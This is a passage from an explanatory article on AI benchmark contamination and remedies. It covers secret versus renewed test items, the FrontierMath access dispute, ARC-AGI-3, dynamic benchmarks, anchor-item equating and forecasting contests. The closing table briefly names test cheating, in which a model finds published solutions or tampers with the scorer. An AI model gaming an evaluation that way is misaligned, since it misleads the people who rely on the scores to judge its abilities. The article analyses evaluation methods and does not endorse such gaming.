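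| NIST's AITE | Scores with measures of uncertainty | Few tasks, and only volunteers take part |

### What secrecy costs

When items are secret, outsiders can't look for mistakes in them, so a wrong answer key can stay in use for longer. Anyone could examine SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and report lenient tests. But most FrontierMath problems were private, and Epoch AI didn't correct the errors in them until 2026, more than a year after launch.

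Truong and colleagues recommend hiding a benchmark's questions and answers but publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They compare this to the SAT, the American college admission test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. This is a sensible compromise, but the published material wouldn't reveal errors in the answer key. To find those, independent reviewers would still need to see the questions and answers under a confidentiality agreement, or the owner could publish a random sample and then retire it.

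Truong and colleagues also note that, unlike a student who remembers only a few questions after an exam, a developer's servers can record every question a tester sends, and those records could later become training data. Their review of economic theory includes models in which secrecy backfires. For instance, developers who pool their results can work out more about a hidden test than those who work alone.

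Material that a model can't see during an evaluation may still have been in its training data. Some Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks have requirements that appear only in the tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports an experiment in which Kimi-K3.1-Pro was asked to list its instructions for one of these tasks, on musical harmony, and was given the start of its reasoning. The model listed all four vocal ranges that the tests check, though none of them was in the instructions. This suggests that the tests were in its training data but doesn't prove it, because harmony textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, and a knowledgeable model might guess them.

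### Who could see FrontierMath

A dispute over FrontierMath shows that a benchmark's owner can lose trust even without proof of misuse. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known this. Truong and colleagues cite the criticism, which TechCrunch reported in January 2025, as an example of the conflicts of interest that private benchmarks can create.

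Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he said it should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and Epoch AI was holding some back for independent checks. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said the organisation couldn't vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation.

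The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This shows why independent testing matters, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different set of problems.

A developer that keeps a promise not to train on the problems could still benefit from seeing them. It could choose similar training material, or test many versions of a model and release the one that does best. To rule this out, the benchmark's owner would have to withhold the problems and limit the number of scores it reports.

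### Secret items that are easy to imitate

A developer can also prepare for a hidden test without seeing any of it, if the public examples are similar enough. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the latest version, describes how. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times could cover most kinds of puzzle in the hidden set.

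The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, perhaps unintentionally. Its evidence includes a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's data files represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't explain the code or mention ARC. The model had evidently seen ARC data in training, but this doesn't show that it had practised on millions of imitation puzzles or that any hidden test puzzles had leaked.

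For version 3, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. The paper argues that hidden tasks should now differ in kind from the public examples. An early result supports this. When the foundation published the paper, leading models scored below 1% on the whole benchmark, but The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on one known game with a hand-built harness. Evidently, a score on a game that developers have prepared for can be a poor guide to how a model would handle an unfamiliar one.

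### Replacing the items

A dynamic benchmark keeps adding new items because its existing ones will become public. LiveBench, which began in 2024, draws on recent sources such as mathematics contests, research papers and news articles, and uses only questions with answers that a program can check. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and records when each appeared, so a tester can score a model only on problems newer than its training data.

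A dynamic benchmark needs continual renewal because newer models may have trained on its old questions. Any model released in 2026, for example, may have trained on a 2024 contest problem that was new to the models of early 2024. Renewed or hidden test sets may still fail to separate the best models. LiveBench's top five were nearly tied in the data that Akhtar and colleagues collected.

SWE-bench-Live, which researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere launched in 2025, applies the same idea to software repair by regularly adding recent GitHub issues. In its first results, one combination of model and harness resolved about 43% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19% of the new issues. The new issues were not screened for clarity, which could explain a drop of this size without any contamination. OpenAI had screened the Verified items, and GPT-4o scored about twice as high on them as on the original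 SWE-bench.

New problems also take time to write, so each batch may be small. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports on First Proof, which sets mathematical problems that models haven't seen before. In June 2026, the best model solved 6 of the 10 problems. The 95% interval runs from 31% to 83%, so a second model with a true success rate 20 points higher could easily have got the same score. The result is also dated, because newer models have since replaced those tested.

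### When a lower score means progress

Replacing a benchmark's items makes scores from different years hard to compare. Suppose last year's model scored 70% on the old version and this year's model scores 65% on the new one. The new model may be worse or the new items may be harder, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

The most direct solution is to run last year's model on the new items. If it scores 52% on them, this year's model is clearly better. But companies withdraw old models, and rerunning dozens of them is expensive.

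Exam boards solve the same problem with anchor items, which are questions that appear in both versions. They combine these with item response theory, a family of statistical models that places test-takers and questions on one scale. A common version is

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a, called its discrimination, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a is 1 for every item, this is the same formula that NIST used for GPQA-Diamond, and a score converts to the scale by taking its log-odds.

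Set the difficulty of the old items, including the anchors, at 0, and suppose that this year's model gets 80% of the anchors right. Treating all the items in each group as equally difficult, the calculation is:

last year's ability = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

this year's ability = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

difficulty of new items = 1.39 − ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 1.39 − 0.62 = 0.77

last year's model on new items = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.85 − 0.77))) = 52%.

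The apparent 5-point fall was therefore a rise of 10 points on the old items and 13 on the new ones.

This conclusion depends on having enough anchors. With only 50, the 95% interval for this year's 80% runs from 67% to 89% and includes last year's 70%, so there may have been no progress. With 200, it runs from 74% to 85% and excludes 70%. A paired comparison would be more precise if the tester had kept last year's marks for each anchor.

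Anchors are also the oldest items in the new version, so they are the most likely to have leaked. If this year's model really has an accuracy of 70% and gets the other 10% of the anchors right from memory, the calculation will show progress that never happened. The anchors should therefore stay hidden, and the tester should check whether new models have improved on them much more than on other items of similar difficulty. A single ability score can also mislead if the new version tests a different mixture of skills.

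Epoch AI's index of 59 benchmarks uses a similar method on a larger scale. It treats each benchmark roughly as item response theory treats a test question, and it links the benchmarks through models tested on several of them.

### Questions about the future

Forecasting tests avoid leaked answers because nobody knows the answers when the models respond. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares AI systems with its professional forecasters on questions about coming events. The questions change every season, so the human team serves as the baseline for comparing AI results across seasons, provided that the team's ability stays about the same.

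*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score per question of a team of leading bots against the professionals. A score of 0 means both sides did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
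| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much 93.5% of the time. On a bell curve, that puts the lead only 0.08 standard errors from zero, so

standard error = 0.26 / 0.08 ≈ 3.2 points,

and the 95% interval runs from a bot lead of about 6 points to a human lead of about 6.5. The result is a statistical tie, but it doesn't establish that the teams are equally good. It does make another 20-point human lead very implausible. Individually, people still took the top four places, although they took only six of the top ten, compared with nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots made the team's forecasts much worse.

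Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by people it calls Superforecasters, objects to another test, ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI tied to prediction-market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the objection is reasonable. A model can score well by copying a good market price, without any forecasting skill of its own. Questions without a market make such copying harder.

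Forecasting tests are also slow. A question about the next six months takes six months to score, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. If one election decides twenty of the questions, those questions provide much less information than twenty unrelated ones. These tests measure only forecasting, so a firm can't use them to learn which model will repair its code.

### Which remedy addresses which fault

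Hiding or renewing items works best against contamination. Other faults need different remedies, and secrecy can make faulty items harder to find.

| Fault | Hidden items | Renewed items | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | No help, and a small hidden set still has a lucky winner | Little help, unless anchors allow testers to combine versions | More items, repeated runs and confidence intervals |
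| Contamination | Strong protection until items leak, but weaker against practice on similar ones | Strong protection for items newer than the training data | Running the model on the tester's own machines |
| Developer selection | Good protection if the final set counts only once | Luck on the old items disappears with the next version | The Ladder rule, and disclosure of every version tested |
| Test cheating | Prevents a model from finding published solutions, but not from tampering with the scorer | The same, until solutions to the new items appear online | A secure test environment and checks of each attempt |
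| Faulty items | Outsiders can't find the errors | Old errors go, but new items bring new ones | Independent review, including answers marked correct |
| Wrong construct | No help | No help if the new items are of the same kind | Comparison with other tests and with real work |
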